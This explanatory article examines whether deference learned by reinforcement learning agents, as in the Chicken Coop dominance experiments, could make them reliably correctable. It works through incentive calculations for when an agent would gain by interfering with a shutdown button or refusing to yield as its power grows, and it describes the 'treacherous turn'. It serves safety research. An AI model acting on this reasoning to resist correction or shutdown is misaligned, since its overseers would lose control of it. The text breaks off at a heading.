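# Whether learned social deference in reinforcement learning agents could make them reliably correctable

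## What dominance, deference and correctability mean

Deference means yielding to another party in a conflict or disagreement, whatever the reason. Hens, mice and people all defer. When reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error, come into conflict repeatedly, some can learn to press their claims and others to give way. Deference appeals to people who work on AI safety because the builders of an AI system want to be able to correct it, retrain it and switch it off, and an agent that had learned to yield to them would let them.

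Suppose an agent has stopped all ten thousand times its operator told it to, and throughout that period the operator could have cut the power anyway. If the agent later controls enough servers and money to benefit from refusing, will it still stop?

Even ten thousand stops on command would not show that an agent is reliably correctable, because agents with quite different reasons for stopping would produce the same record. Reliability depends on why the agent stops and whether that reason still holds when relative power changes. Relative power means how well each side would fare if neither gave way, including the help of allies and tools. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by shifting power inside a trained population of agents and then checking whether they still accept correction. The available evidence is indirect and consists of measurements on agents and animals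 in other situations, calculations from game theory, and analogies between these. The analogies, such as those between hens and neural networks, are much weaker evidence than measurements on either.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent has a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action. After acting, the agent receives a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. If giving way to agent 3 brings more reward than fighting it, training pushes the policy toward giving way, even though nobody programmed that behavior.

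When several agents learn at once, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, which changes as they learn. Fighting agent 3 might raise an agent's reward early in training but lower it sharply later, once agent 3 has learned to fight back. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained small groups this way and found that the agents developed ranks without being programmed to.

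Training usually stops at some point, which makes it harder to tell whether deference persists. A policy that no longer updates may keep yielding to the same opponent long after the balance of power has shifted, because nothing in its observations reveals the shift. Its deference has persisted only in a weak sense, since it could end as soon as learning resumes.

### Dominance

Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian, began collecting data on chickens at the age of ten. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) describes how he learned to tell the birds apart and noticed that the pecks went in one direction. Some hens could peck all the others, and some were pecked by every other hen. He published the observations in 1922 and called the order a *Hackliste*, or pecking order, which biologists now call a dominance hierarchy.

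Holme (2022) points out in *Universality out of order* that the hen that pecks the other need not be the stronger, bigger or older of the two. The pair seemed to settle which hen would dominate when they first met, and this stayed the same unless some rare incident reversed it. Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that a moment's courage or luck often decided the outcome.

Later researchers disagreed about what dominance meant. Some primatologists measured it by access to food or mates, found that these measures often conflicted, and argued about whether dominance belonged to an animal or to a relationship. The field settled on a definition from a review by Drews. Dominance is a pattern in the repeated hostile encounters of two individuals, in which the same one consistently wins and the other yields by default instead of escalating. The consistent winner is dominant in that pair, and the other is subordinate.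 Because dominance belongs to the pair, a hen does not carry it with her into another flock. A group's dominance hierarchy is the pattern of all its pair relationships, and it is linear if it contains no cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

*The concept of social dominance* (1974) argued that ordinary learning, before and during a particular dominance relationship, can explain why encounters become predictable, and that the subordinate's behaviour usually determines how they go. This makes the comparison with learning agents more plausible, since their deference would also be a learned tendency to give way.

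Strauss and colleagues list several sources of dominance, such as body size in male elephant seals and rank inherited from the mother in spotted hyenas. They also describe winner and loser effects, in which winning or losing one contest raises or lowers an animal's chance of winning the next, even against a new opponent. In *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, Chase and Lindquist (2016) reviewed evidence from small groups of hens and cichlid fish and found serious faults in the standard view that each individual's rank reflects how much of some valued quality it has. So the fact that A dominates B is weak evidence about who would win an all-out fight, and weaker evidence still about what B would do after it grew.

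### Correctability

The AI literature has its own word for the behaviour that overseers want, an overseer being the person or system entitled to correct, retrain or shut down an agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible (correctable, in plainer English) if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They require at least four things of it:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
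2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, which must be correctable too.

For the special case of a shutdown button, they list more exact requirements. The agent's goals should make it shut down when somebody presses the button, give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press, lead it to build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise leave it pursuing its ordinary task. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, say more briefly that the agent follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

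These requirements do not depend on whether the agent or its overseer is stronger, so an agent does not meet them if it complies only while its overseer could force it to.

An agent might resist correction because it would interfere with the agent's present goal. LessWrong's *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its programmers change it to prefer bottle caps, the future will contain fewer stamps, which is a bad outcome by its present goal. Being switched off is bad for the same reason. The argument assumes only that the agent has a goal and can foresee what correction would do to that goal, not that it feels spite or fears death.

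Soares and colleagues turn this into a small model. As an example with invented numbers, suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and the overseer has a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Now suppose interfering would disrupt the agent's ordinary work, lowering the value of carrying on to 9, but would cut the chance of a press to 10%. The agent then expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 from interfering, so it interferes. For a weaker agent, interfering might lower the value of carrying on to 7 and cut the chance of a press only to 45%. That agent would expect 0.55 × 7 + 0.45 × 2 = 4.75 from interfering, so it leaves the button alone.

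In general, interference pays when

δ(v − s) > pχ

where χ is the cost of interfering, δ is the reduction in the chance of a press, v is what carrying on is worth after paying the cost, s is what shutdown is worth, and p is the chance that nobody would have pressed anyway. The strong agent and the weak one have exactly the same goal. All that differs is how cheaply and how effectively each can resist, which is a large part of what relative power means. Raising s looks like an easy remedy, but Soares and colleagues show that if shutdown is worth too much the agent has an incentive to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing harm until somebody presses the button.

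They also mention a worse case in a footnote. An agent that knows its programmers meant it to have a different goal could pursue their goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and then switch to its own. Its record before the switch could be excellent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this behavior the "treacherous turn" in 2014.

This calculation applies to agents that maximise the expected value of a fixed goal. A trained neural network may not be such an agent, and the model doesn't measure any existing system. But it does show that a weak agent can behave well and still have an ongoing reason to resist correction.

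Correctability is also different from obeying everybody. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents built on language models, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals (the parties with a rightful claim to direct it), from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. It calls designing agents that accept legitimate authority but refuse misuse an unsolved problem. Submission in the animal sense is narrower, meaning deference to a party that has won a conflict or looks likely to win it. But it has a related fault, because the winner may have no rightful claim to be obeyed. An agent that deferred in this way would obey a thief who had seized the controls, and might stop obeying the rightful overseer who had lost them.

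Correctability also does not guarantee good results. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do its overseer net harm, and that a beneficial agent can refuse correction.

### Four reasons for yielding

**Fear of losing.** Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk in parallel, and only then lock antlers. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, explain such sequences as assessment. The rivals learn more at each stage about who would win a dangerous fight, and the one that expects to lose can withdraw before the fight starts. A change in power can end this kind of deference simply by altering the subordinate's estimate of its chances, though the estimate may change before or after the power does. In University of Cincinnati's *Unlocking the mysteries of the pecking order* (2022), the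 biologist Elizabeth Hobson observes that an animal whose rank rests on aggression alone can be replaced as soon as it lets down its guard.

Fear can also fail without any change in power. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. Leimar and McNamara make the general point that a weaker contestant has no incentive to withdraw if the loser has no future reproduction to protect. By analogy, permanent shutdown might put an agent in a comparable position, and the inequality above is consistent with this. If the button is certain to be pressed without interference, p and the right-hand side are both zero, so any interference with some chance of success benefits the agent as long as carrying on is still worth more than shutdown.

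A **convention** is a stable way of settling conflicts that could equally well have favoured the other party. Driving on the right, for example, works no better than driving on the left. Early game theorists predicted that animals might use a convention in which the owner of a territory keeps it and the intruder leaves. A field experiment on speckled wood butterflies seemed to confirm this. The experimenter netted a male that held a patch of sunlight, waited for another male to move in, and released the first; the new owner won every time. In later observations, however, returning owners typically recaptured their patch after an aerial contest. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners tend to win mainly because they fight better or value the territory more. Pure convention may therefore be rarer in nature than early game theory suggested.

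Where a convention does hold, yielding remains the subordinate's best move even after it grows stronger, as long as it expects the dominant party to press its claim and a clash would still be worse for it than giving way. A change in power breaks the convention only if it changes one of these conditions. Deference based on convention can therefore survive some changes in power that deference based on fear would not, and the payoffs determine how large those changes can be.

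**Belief that the other knows better.** A ship's captain could overpower the harbour pilot but follows the pilot's directions, believing that the pilot knows the harbour better. The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White call this kind of influence prestige, which people grant voluntarily to the skilled or knowledgeable, and distinguish it from dominance, which is influence through threat or fear. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* reports that prestige and dominance appear as distinct routes to rank in both small-scale traditional communities and industrial societies.

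A subordinate that defers because its superior knows more still has that reason after it grows stronger. It loses the reason if the gap in knowledge closes, or if it comes to believe that the gap has closed. This is little reassurance for an AI system, since the improvements that make it more powerful will often make it more knowledgeable as well. The belief can also be wrong. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that neither prestige nor dominance rank was related to knowledge of the task at hand, so people do not reliably defer to whoever knows most. LessWrong's page describes a more demanding version, the "hard problem" of corrigibility, in which an agent understands that it may be flawed, even in how it judges its own flaws, and therefore lets a less flawed system modify it even when the modification looks wrong. Such an agent would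 not extract what its overseer knows and then carry out the correction itself.

**A motive to be corrected.** Here the agent accepts correction because its goals rank doing so above the task. Nayebi's design gives deference its own score, weighted so heavily that no gain on the task can outweigh it. Relative power does not affect this ranking. If training instilled the motive, the deference ends only when the motive itself changes, for example through retraining, self-modification or faulty copying into a successor. More power could matter indirectly, by giving the agent more ways to alter itself and by bringing it into situations its training never covered.

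A penalty for resisting does not amount to such a motive. Soares and colleagues object that an agent penalized for deception still has its old incentive to mislead, and will search for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The penalty only adds a deterrent, whose effect depends on who can enforce it.

An agent may have several of these reasons to yield at once, and while it is weak they all produce the same behaviour. But an agent that yields out of fear will yield to whoever is stronger, one that follows a convention will yield to whoever holds the right role or identity, and one that believes others know better will yield to whoever seems to be the expert. Only a motive that its designers have tied to the entitled overseer makes an agent yield to them because they are the overseer. An experimenter who separates the strong party from the entitled one can therefore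 learn something about an agent's reason before the agent is powerful enough for the wrong reason to be dangerous.

### Two hopes

Some people who see promise in social deference may hope that AI systems could give way to humans by default, as a subordinate hen does to a dominant one. This hope depends on the systems continuing to defer even after humans lose their advantage in power.

Rachum and colleagues hypothesise that agents shaped by social pressures like ours may make decisions in ways that human operators recognise, which would make the agents easier to interpret and correct. This doesn't require humans to rank above machines. The agents could have conflicts only with each other, and the benefit would come from people understanding the resulting behaviour. However, an operator might understand why such an agent was refusing to shut down and still need another way to stop it.

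## Six learning agents and a game of Chicken

Rachum and colleagues reduced conflict between agents to one choice with two options. In the game of Chicken, a player can press its claim, which game theorists call playing hawk, or yield, which they call playing dove. Both players choose at once. Each agent's reward for a round was:

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | R = 0 | S = −2 |
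| Agent plays hawk | T = 5 | P = −10 |

An agent that presses while its opponent yields gains 5, and the opponent loses 2. If both press, each loses 10. A game counts as Chicken whenever T > R > S > P.

An agent does better by yielding if it expects its opponent to press (−2 rather than −10), and by pressing if it expects its opponent to yield (5 rather than 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, each with one agent pressing and the other yielding. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own move. The players face identical payoffs, so the rules don't favor either one.

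Learning can still produce a winner, because small differences grow. If the opponent plays hawk with probability q, yielding earns −2q on average and playing hawk earns 5(1 − q) − 10q, or 5 − 15q. Playing hawk earns more when q is below 5/13, about 38%. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that early in training A happens to play hawk against B 45% of the time, while B plays hawk against A 35% of the time. B earns −0.9 by yielding and −1.75 by playing hawk, so training pushes B toward yielding. A earns −0.7 by yielding and −0.25 by playing hawk, so training pushes A toward playing hawk. The gap widens until A nearly always plays hawk and B nearly always yields. If the early rates had been reversed, B would have become the hawk and A would have yielded.

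A settled pair earns a total of 3 per round, compared with 0 if both yield and a loss of 20 if both press. Taking turns would earn the same total and split it evenly, but the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not keep track of whose turn it was.

### Three hundred populations

Rachum and colleagues extended the game to a group and called it Chicken Coop. At the start of each episode, the program splits six agents at random into three pairs. Each pair plays one round, and the episode ends. An agent observes only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5. Chicken Coop was designed to produce ranks from as few assumptions as possible, whereas earlier simulations such as SocDom and DomWorld were designed to reproduce animal behaviour faithfully.

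Each agent had its own neural network, trained to earn more reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a single update can change the policy. Updates came after every 512 episodes, in which any given pair would have met about 100 times. Agents trained only within their own population of six, so each population could develop its own order.

An agent's aggressiveness is the share of its rounds in which it plays hawk. Rachum and colleagues defined a pair's rapport as the absolute difference between the two agents' aggressiveness toward each other. (The name is a little misleading, since two agents that always yield to each other have a rapport of zero.) They counted a rapport above 0.55 as a dominance relationship. If A plays hawk in 90% of its rounds with B, and B does so in 10%, their rapport is 0.8 and A is dominant. If the shares are 70% and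 20%, their rapport is 0.5, which is too low to count.

Rachum and colleagues report in the short version of their paper that all 300 populations settled into a hierarchy. Each agent's overall aggressiveness ended up close to one of a few evenly spaced levels. Pairwise dominance would produce this pattern, since an agent that dominates three of its five opponents plays hawk in about three-fifths of its rounds.

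The agents' ranks looked arbitrary. The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies. Most appeared in only one population, and none appeared in more than three. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle.

Six agents form 15 pairs, and in each pair either agent can defer to the other, so there are 2^15 = 32,768 possible patterns. Only 720 of them, about 2%, are linear, one for each way of ranking six agents from top to bottom. If a separate coin toss had settled each pair, only six or seven of the 300 populations would have been linear. At least 249 were, because the 17 cyclic patterns each appeared at most three times and so account for no more than 51 populations.

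The counts can also be used to check whether the ranks were arbitrary. If each cyclic pattern appeared once, 283 populations were linear. Drawing 283 times from 720 equally likely orders would give about 234 different orders on average, and the observed number was 231. If one agent, such as agent 0, had a large built-in advantage, the same orders would have come up more often, leaving fewer distinct ones.

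### Why there were so few cycles

Something must link an agent's relationships with its different opponents, or cycles would be common. Most likely, what an agent learns from playing one opponent affects how it treats the others, though this is an inference, because Rachum and colleagues did not measure it directly. An agent uses the same network against every opponent. When it loses 10 points in a clash with agent 3, training adjusts weights that also affect how it plays against agent 5, so learning to yield to agent 3 probably makes it somewhat more ready to yield to agent 5. Success would carry over in the same way. The result would resemble the winner and loser effects that biologists find in animals.

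The networks' random starting weights could also explain part of the ranking. They may make one agent slightly more likely than the rest to play hawk against any opponent. That agent would tend to finish near the top even if nothing it learned about one opponent affected its play against another.

An experiment with transplanted agents helps to separate these explanations. Rachum and colleagues first trained ten populations until they had settled. They then combined zero to four experienced agents from a population with untrained ("naive") agents to make a new group of six, and trained the naive agents. They repeated this procedure 30 times for each original population. Each naive agent took over the number of an agent that had stayed behind, so the researchers could test whether the newcomers would end up in the same order as the agents they replaced.

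Rachum and colleagues looked only at pairs of naive agents and counted how many had the same dominant agent as in the original hierarchy. Chance would give 50%. With two experienced agents and four naive ones, the median was 80%. Four naive agents make six pairs, so a single run can give 67% or 83% but not 80%, and the reported figure is presumably five pairs out of six.

The experienced agents were not in those pairs, so they could influence them only through what the naive agents learned from playing against experienced ones. Suppose the original order ran from agent 0 at the top to agent 5 at the bottom, and agents 2 and 4 are the experienced ones. Both yield to agents 0 and 1, which learn to press. Both press against agent 5, which learns to yield. Agent 4 yields to agent 3, but agent 2 does not. If the naive agents carry these habits into their meetings with each other, 0 and 1 will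 dominate 3, and 3 will dominate 5, as before. Only the order of 0 and 1 is left to chance, because the experienced agents treated them identically.

This account yields a rough prediction if we assume that two naive agents reproduce the old order whenever an experienced agent ranks between them, and that chance decides otherwise. Across all the places two experienced agents could occupy in a linear order of six, a mean of 75% of naive pairs would keep the old order, with a median of five pairs out of six. That agrees with the reported result, although one matching number cannot rule out other mechanisms. Random starting weights cannot explain the result, since the newcomers' weights had nothing to do with the old hierarchy, but such weights may have helped to form the original hierarchies.

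If learned deference does carry over in this way, an agent trained to yield to one overseer might yield more readily to a new one, but also to an intruder. An agent that kept winning its conflicts with other agents might also become more willing to resist the people in charge of it. Nobody has tested any of this in Chicken Coop, where all the parties were agents of the same kind.

### Yielding to a number

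Rachum and colleagues also tested whether the ranks depended on agents recognising each other. They replaced the opponent's number with a random one in 0% to 100% of rounds, in steps of 10%, and trained ten populations at each level. Rapport rose as agents could identify their opponents more accurately.

This makes sense because an agent in the middle of a hierarchy has to press against some opponents and yield to others, which it can't do if it can't tell them apart. A cruder order is still possible without recognition. With these payoffs, two agents that always press and four that always yield would be in equilibrium, since none of the six could gain by switching. In the simulations in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo, 2018), groups of ten individuals that knew only their own records of wins and losses also mostly formed basic hierarchies.

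The learned deference is also narrow, because the policy's only input is the opponent's number. Any agent that appeared under the number 3 would be treated exactly as agent 3 is. If agent 3 were the overseer, an impostor using its number could take over its authority at once, and the real agent 3 would lose that authority if it returned under another number.

### What holds the ranks in place

When a subordinate plays hawk against its dominant, the dominant usually plays hawk too, and both lose 10. Rachum and colleagues call this a sanction, a penalty that others impose on an agent for challenging a rank, and they see every agent above the lowest rank as an enforcer of the hierarchy. The loss does work as a sanction, but no agent has to intend it as punishment. The dominant agent was going to play hawk anyway, because doing so has earned it reward against this opponent.

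The sanction also hurts the enforcer more than the challenger. A challenge lowers the subordinate's payoff from −2 to −10, a loss of 8, and the dominant's from 5 to −10, a loss of 15. If the subordinate challenged in more than 5/13 of their rounds, the dominant would do better to give way, and further training would push it in that direction. Suppose the dominant gave way after 20 clashes (an invented figure). The challenger would have lost 160, but it would then get 7 more per round than it did before the challenges, so it would be ahead after another 23 rounds.

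The agents did not do this because their training gave them no reason to. An episode ends after one round, so PPO credits a challenge only with its immediate result, which is bad. It doesn't account for how the challenge may change the opponent's play later. Some other algorithms do account for how opponents learn. Rachum and colleagues suggest trying them in Chicken Coop, and expect that an agent might then act to get others to rank it higher.

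This is a serious weakness in the case for learned deference. A subordinate with some foresight could try to overturn its rank by refusing to yield for long enough, without becoming any stronger. A dominant agent with equal foresight might hold out too, so this would not always work. But these subordinates deferred partly because they could not plan, and the AI systems people want to oversee are mostly ones that can plan.

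Even among agents that cannot plan, the ranks did not always last. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, which let each update change the policy more, agents held one rank for a number of generations and then drifted to another. The stability in the main experiment was therefore partly due to slow learning. In Chicken Coop, ranks changed even though all the agents remained equally strong. Rachum and colleagues liken this to rank change in animals. Strauss and Shizuka (2022), reviewing that subject, observe that biologists know hierarchies change but usually treat them as static for practical reasons.

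### Rank without strength

All the agents in a population faced the same payoffs and learned by the same algorithm. None could win a clash, because both sides lost 10. The agents in every pair were equally powerful throughout.

Rank in Chicken Coop was therefore pure convention. A subordinate yielded because it had learned that this particular opponent would not yield, and that yielding brought a higher reward than clashing. It had no estimate of the opponent's strength and no reason to think the opponent knew better, and it received no reward for deference itself.

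The experiment is useful because it shows that learned deference can start without a difference in power, but it cannot show what such a difference would do. Rachum and colleagues cite a version of Chicken by Przepiorka and others in which players have different capabilities, and people form hierarchies whether or not they know those capabilities at the outset. They chose plain Chicken because they wanted the simplest environment that could produce dominance. No agent in any of their experiments grew stronger after the ranks had formed, so for now we can only calculate whether an agent that did would keep deferring.

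### The comparison with hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with two sets of animal data. One covers hens from 14 captive groups of four white Leghorns, which Ivan Chase and others had watched for two consecutive days. They plotted average aggressiveness at each rank for the hens and the agents side by side, and compared the plots by eye. Both hens and agents tended to keep their positions, whether high or low.

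The likeness is real but doesn't prove much. Sorting individuals by rank before plotting them will make almost any hierarchy look orderly. The plot of agents also leaves out every population with a cycle. The steps between the agents' ranks are even because each agent has five opponents, and each one it dominates adds a fifth to its aggressiveness. And the agents could not avoid a confrontation, since the program paired them in every episode.

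Rachum and colleagues made a more detailed comparison with mice, using 20 groups of 12 males of the CD-1 laboratory strain that Williamson and others had observed for 22 days. They compared these groups with 30 populations of 12 agents, measuring how often a single individual held each rank, from first to twelfth, instead of sharing it with others in a cycle. In both the mice and the agents, the top and bottom ranks were the clearest, and cycles were more common in the middle.

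Two choices weaken this match. Rachum and colleagues trained these agents at a learning rate 15 times higher than in the main experiment, which they say they picked to make the agents and the mice as similar as possible. The match therefore cannot count as a successful prediction of the mouse data. They also had many animals to choose from. In his newsletter (*Research update*, 2023), Rachum describes looking through DomArchive, a collection drawn from 436 papers on dominance, and settling on the mouse study as the best data he found, but he does not say there what made it the best.

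The pattern would be hard to avoid, because any process that makes an almost linear order with a few random reversals should leave the top and bottom ranks clearest, whether in mice or neural networks. If 12 individuals are ranked in a perfect line, reversing one relationship between two individuals two ranks apart, so that the third dominates the first, for example, puts three neighbouring ranks into a cycle. This can happen in ten places. The top rank is in only one of these possible cycles, while each rank from third to tenth is in three.

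Hobson and colleagues found similar evidence in a broader survey of aggression in 172 animal groups from 85 species. In 133 of the groups (77%), the pattern was consistent with a simple rule of attacking any subordinate, regardless of how far below it ranked. Chicken Coop agents behave much like this, playing hawk against all their subordinates. But Hobson and colleagues warn that very different mental processes may produce the same pattern. Correctability depends on why an agent yields, and we can infer little about that from the shape of a hierarchy.

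There is also newer evidence that mouse rank is less arbitrary than the agents' ranks were. In *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies*, Reinwald, Ghanayem and colleagues (2026) housed 79 male mice in groups of nine or ten and mixed the groups between rounds of about three weeks. The enclosure contained narrow tubes, and when two mice met head-on in one, one had to back out, much like in Chicken. A mouse's rank in these encounters tended to stay the same when its companions changed, and was associated with some of the animal's physical and cognitive traits.

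So mice bring part of their rank with them. That part might come from strength, temperament or a habit of winning, and the mice were adults with many past encounters. They were also a different strain from the CD-1 mice, so their results may not carry over exactly. Still, they contrast with Chicken Coop, where the network started with no history and no agent was stronger than another. Spillover might give a trained agent something like a rank it carries between groups, but Rachum and colleagues moved experienced agents only into groups of naive ones. Mixing experienced agents from different hierarchies would have been a closer parallel to the mice.

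Much else about animal conflict is missing from the game. A clash carries a penalty of 10 but leaves no wound to make the next fight harder. Agents cannot form alliances, size each other up before committing themselves, or signal submission to end a fight that has begun. Lee, Khan and Curley (2017), in *Major urinary protein levels are associated with social status and context*, found that male mice undergo physiological changes as they become dominant, which help to communicate their new position and may use energy. In Chicken Coop, holding a high rank carries no penalty and always brings more reward than holding a low one. Rachum and colleagues list the lack of such a penalty among the things they would like to change.

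These omissions matter because the missing features would let a subordinate notice a shift in power. An animal that has grown can discover the shift through a display or a scuffle, but a Chicken Coop agent sees a number that would stay the same even if its opponent had become helpless.

### Later work

No independent replication of Chicken Coop appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest parallel is a small study, *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025). It put two agents on the edges of a square grid and rewarded each for reaching the opposite side, with a heavy penalty for colliding and a small one for every step taken. Although the starting positions were symmetrical, one agent learned to go straight across and the other learned to step aside or wait. Whichever agent happened to reach its goal first in training became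 the one that went straight.

This supports the basic finding with a different learning algorithm (deep Q-learning) and a task that involves moving through space. It doesn't extend to hierarchies, which need at least three agents. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many training runs they made.

Fixed roles are not inevitable, however. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), simulated learners played Chicken repeatedly and could take some recent history into account. Some pairs settled into fixed moves, while in others both players kept mixing the two moves at similar rates. In one-off games, the same kinds of learners behaved as standard theory predicts. The clean division into dominant and subordinate may therefore arise partly because Chicken Coop agents remember nothing about earlier rounds.

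Two other recent studies of hierarchy examine how agents depend on or influence one another, rather than which one yields in a conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three agents to push a box together and measured how much each one's actions depended on the others. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, simulated populations in which abilities pass from parents to offspring, and studied who influences whom. Neither study tests whether equal rivals sort themselves into ranks, because the agents in the first shared a goal and those in the second differed in ability.

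Rachum moved on to other questions. In his *Research update* of January 2025, he was trying to get agents to form teams. By his *Research update* of August, he had given up on this for the time being and turned to methods for explaining what RL agents learn. This led to *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), which proposes expressing any behaviour of interest as a number computed from an agent's policy, then investigating why that number is high. The paper analyses how three existing explanation methods could be adapted for this but doesn't implement any of them. Aggressiveness toward a particular opponent would be a natural behaviour to measure, and a working method might help to show why a subordinate yields.

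The effect of shifting power could be tested now, because the paper's code, *Chicken Coop*, is public and includes commands for the main run, the transplants, the identity noise and the groups of 12. An experimenter could let the ranks settle, give one subordinate a milder penalty for clashing, and resume training to see whether it still yields. Testing whether it accepts correction would require adding to the game, because nothing in it corresponds to being retrained or switched off.

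## What the same game predicts when the subordinate grows stronger

The payoffs Rachum and colleagues published for Chicken Coop are enough to calculate when a subordinate that has grown stronger would gain by refusing to yield. The results are calculated from the game rather than measured in any agent, and they assume an agent cares only about its reward.

*Game Theory in the Ecological Context* (Riechert and Hammerstein, 1983) describes a version of the teenage dare behind the game, in which two people steer bicycles or cars at each other. Whoever swerves pays the other $10, and a collision costs each of them $100 in repairs. Swerving is the better choice for a rider who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the other will go straight. If one rider has a lorry instead, and a collision would cost its driver only $5, the lorry driver has no reason to pay $10 for swerving, however determined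 the other rider is.

### When yielding stops paying

Suppose the dominant agent plays hawk with probability q. By yielding, the subordinate earns qS + (1 − q)R on average. By fighting, it earns qP + (1 − q)T. Yielding is better when

q > (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

Here T − R is what the subordinate gains by pressing its claim when the dominant yields, and S − P is what it saves by yielding when the dominant fights. With the published payoffs, these are 5 and 8, which gives 5/13, or 38%.

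If the subordinate grows stronger, so that it loses 4 instead of 10 in a clash while everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to 5/7, or 71%. A settled dominant in Chicken Coop plays hawk almost every time, so the subordinate still does better by yielding and losing 2 than by fighting and losing 4. If the subordinate loses only 2 in a clash, the threshold reaches 100%, and if it loses less than 2, yielding is never the better choice.

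So the subordinate's loss from a clash can fall by almost 80% without giving it a reason to rebel, provided the dominant always plays hawk. But as that loss falls, the dominant can play dove less often before the subordinate has a reason to fight. Suppose the dominant plays hawk 65% of the time and the subordinate 5%. Rachum and colleagues would count that as a dominance relationship, and under their payoffs the subordinate is right to yield. If it loses only 4 from a clash, it would do better to fight.

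### Higher stakes

Yielding can also stop being the better choice for an agent that is no stronger than before, if it has more to lose by yielding. Suppose yielding means being shut down, and the agent loses 9 from this instead of 2. If a clash still means a loss of 10, the threshold is 5/6, or 83%. If the agent loses 12 from shutdown, fighting is better even when the overseer is certain to fight back.

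| Subordinate's situation | S | P | Yielding pays if the dominant fights more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published payoffs | −2 | −10 | 38% of the time |
| Clashes hurt less | −2 | −4 | 71% |
| Clashes hurt as much as yielding | −2 | −2 | 100% (never pays) |
| Clashes hurt less than yielding | −2 | −1 | Never pays |
| Yielding means a costly shutdown | −9 | −10 | 83% |
| Shutdown is worse than a clash | −12 | −10 | Never pays |

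Deference on small matters therefore does not show that an agent will defer on large ones. An agent could yield ten thousand times when yielding reduces its payoff by 2 and still fight the first time yielding would reduce it by 12.

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, reached a similar conclusion about animals. If animals can breed only on a territory, and territories last a long time and are rarely vacant, an intruder that always respects ownership will probably never breed. Like the honeybee queens, it then has little reason to avoid a fight. Grafen calls this the desperado effect, and expects it wherever a rule keeps the same individuals permanently on the losing side. Seniority is different because a young animal that yields to its elders can expect its own turn later, and might lose that turn by fighting.

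Respect for ownership also makes ownership more valuable, because an unchallenged owner keeps its territory for longer. Grafen concludes that such a convention can settle only contests whose outcome does not matter much to the animals. An AI system that must always defer to its overseer seems closer to Grafen's intruder than to his junior animal, because it will never get a turn in the dominant position.

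Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) challenge this argument in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, pointing out that an owner who might lose its territory is as desperate as the intruder. They built a model in which the number of vacancies and the number of rivals depend on how much the population fights. If many intruders die fighting, those that wait face less competition. Full respect for owners was stable when fighting was risky and owners often died of other causes, which opened up vacancies. Where intruders were short-lived and rarely came across a territory, everybody fought, as Grafen would expect. In a stable middle case, owners always defended and intruders sometimes challenged them. *Surplus territory contenders in male red winged blackbirds* reports field results that do not fit the prediction that excluded birds become desperate.

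The prediction depends on how much the subordinate keeps when it yields. If an agent expects its overseer to restart it after a pause, it might lose only 3 by yielding, rather than 9, and the threshold would fall from 83% to 42%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the equivalent losses in a trained network.

### When the dominant backs down

A subordinate that grows stronger may also do the dominant more harm in a clash. If the dominant now loses 50 in a clash instead of 10, its threshold under the same formula falls from 38% to 5/53, or about 9%. Once the subordinate challenges it more often than that, the dominant does better to give way.

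Suppose both changes happen together, so that a clash costs the subordinate 4 and the dominant 50. The old ranks are still an equilibrium, but two agents with these payoffs would be unlikely to arrive at them if they started afresh. Suppose each agent begins with a hawk rate picked at random between 0% and 100%, then moves toward whichever move pays better. Both agents' incentives lead straight to the stronger one winning from about 65% of starting points, and straight to the weaker one winning from fewer than 3%. In the remaining cases, the result depends on which agent learns faster. The old ranks survive because the agents settled them when they were equals, and so begin at one of the few points that lead straight to the weaker one winning.

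Human overseers can lose control even if the agent's reasons for yielding don't change. If a company depends so heavily on an AI system that every confrontation over a correction is ruinous, its managers may stop contesting the system's refusals. Even a few refusals, perhaps accidental, could then change who gives way.

### Inertia

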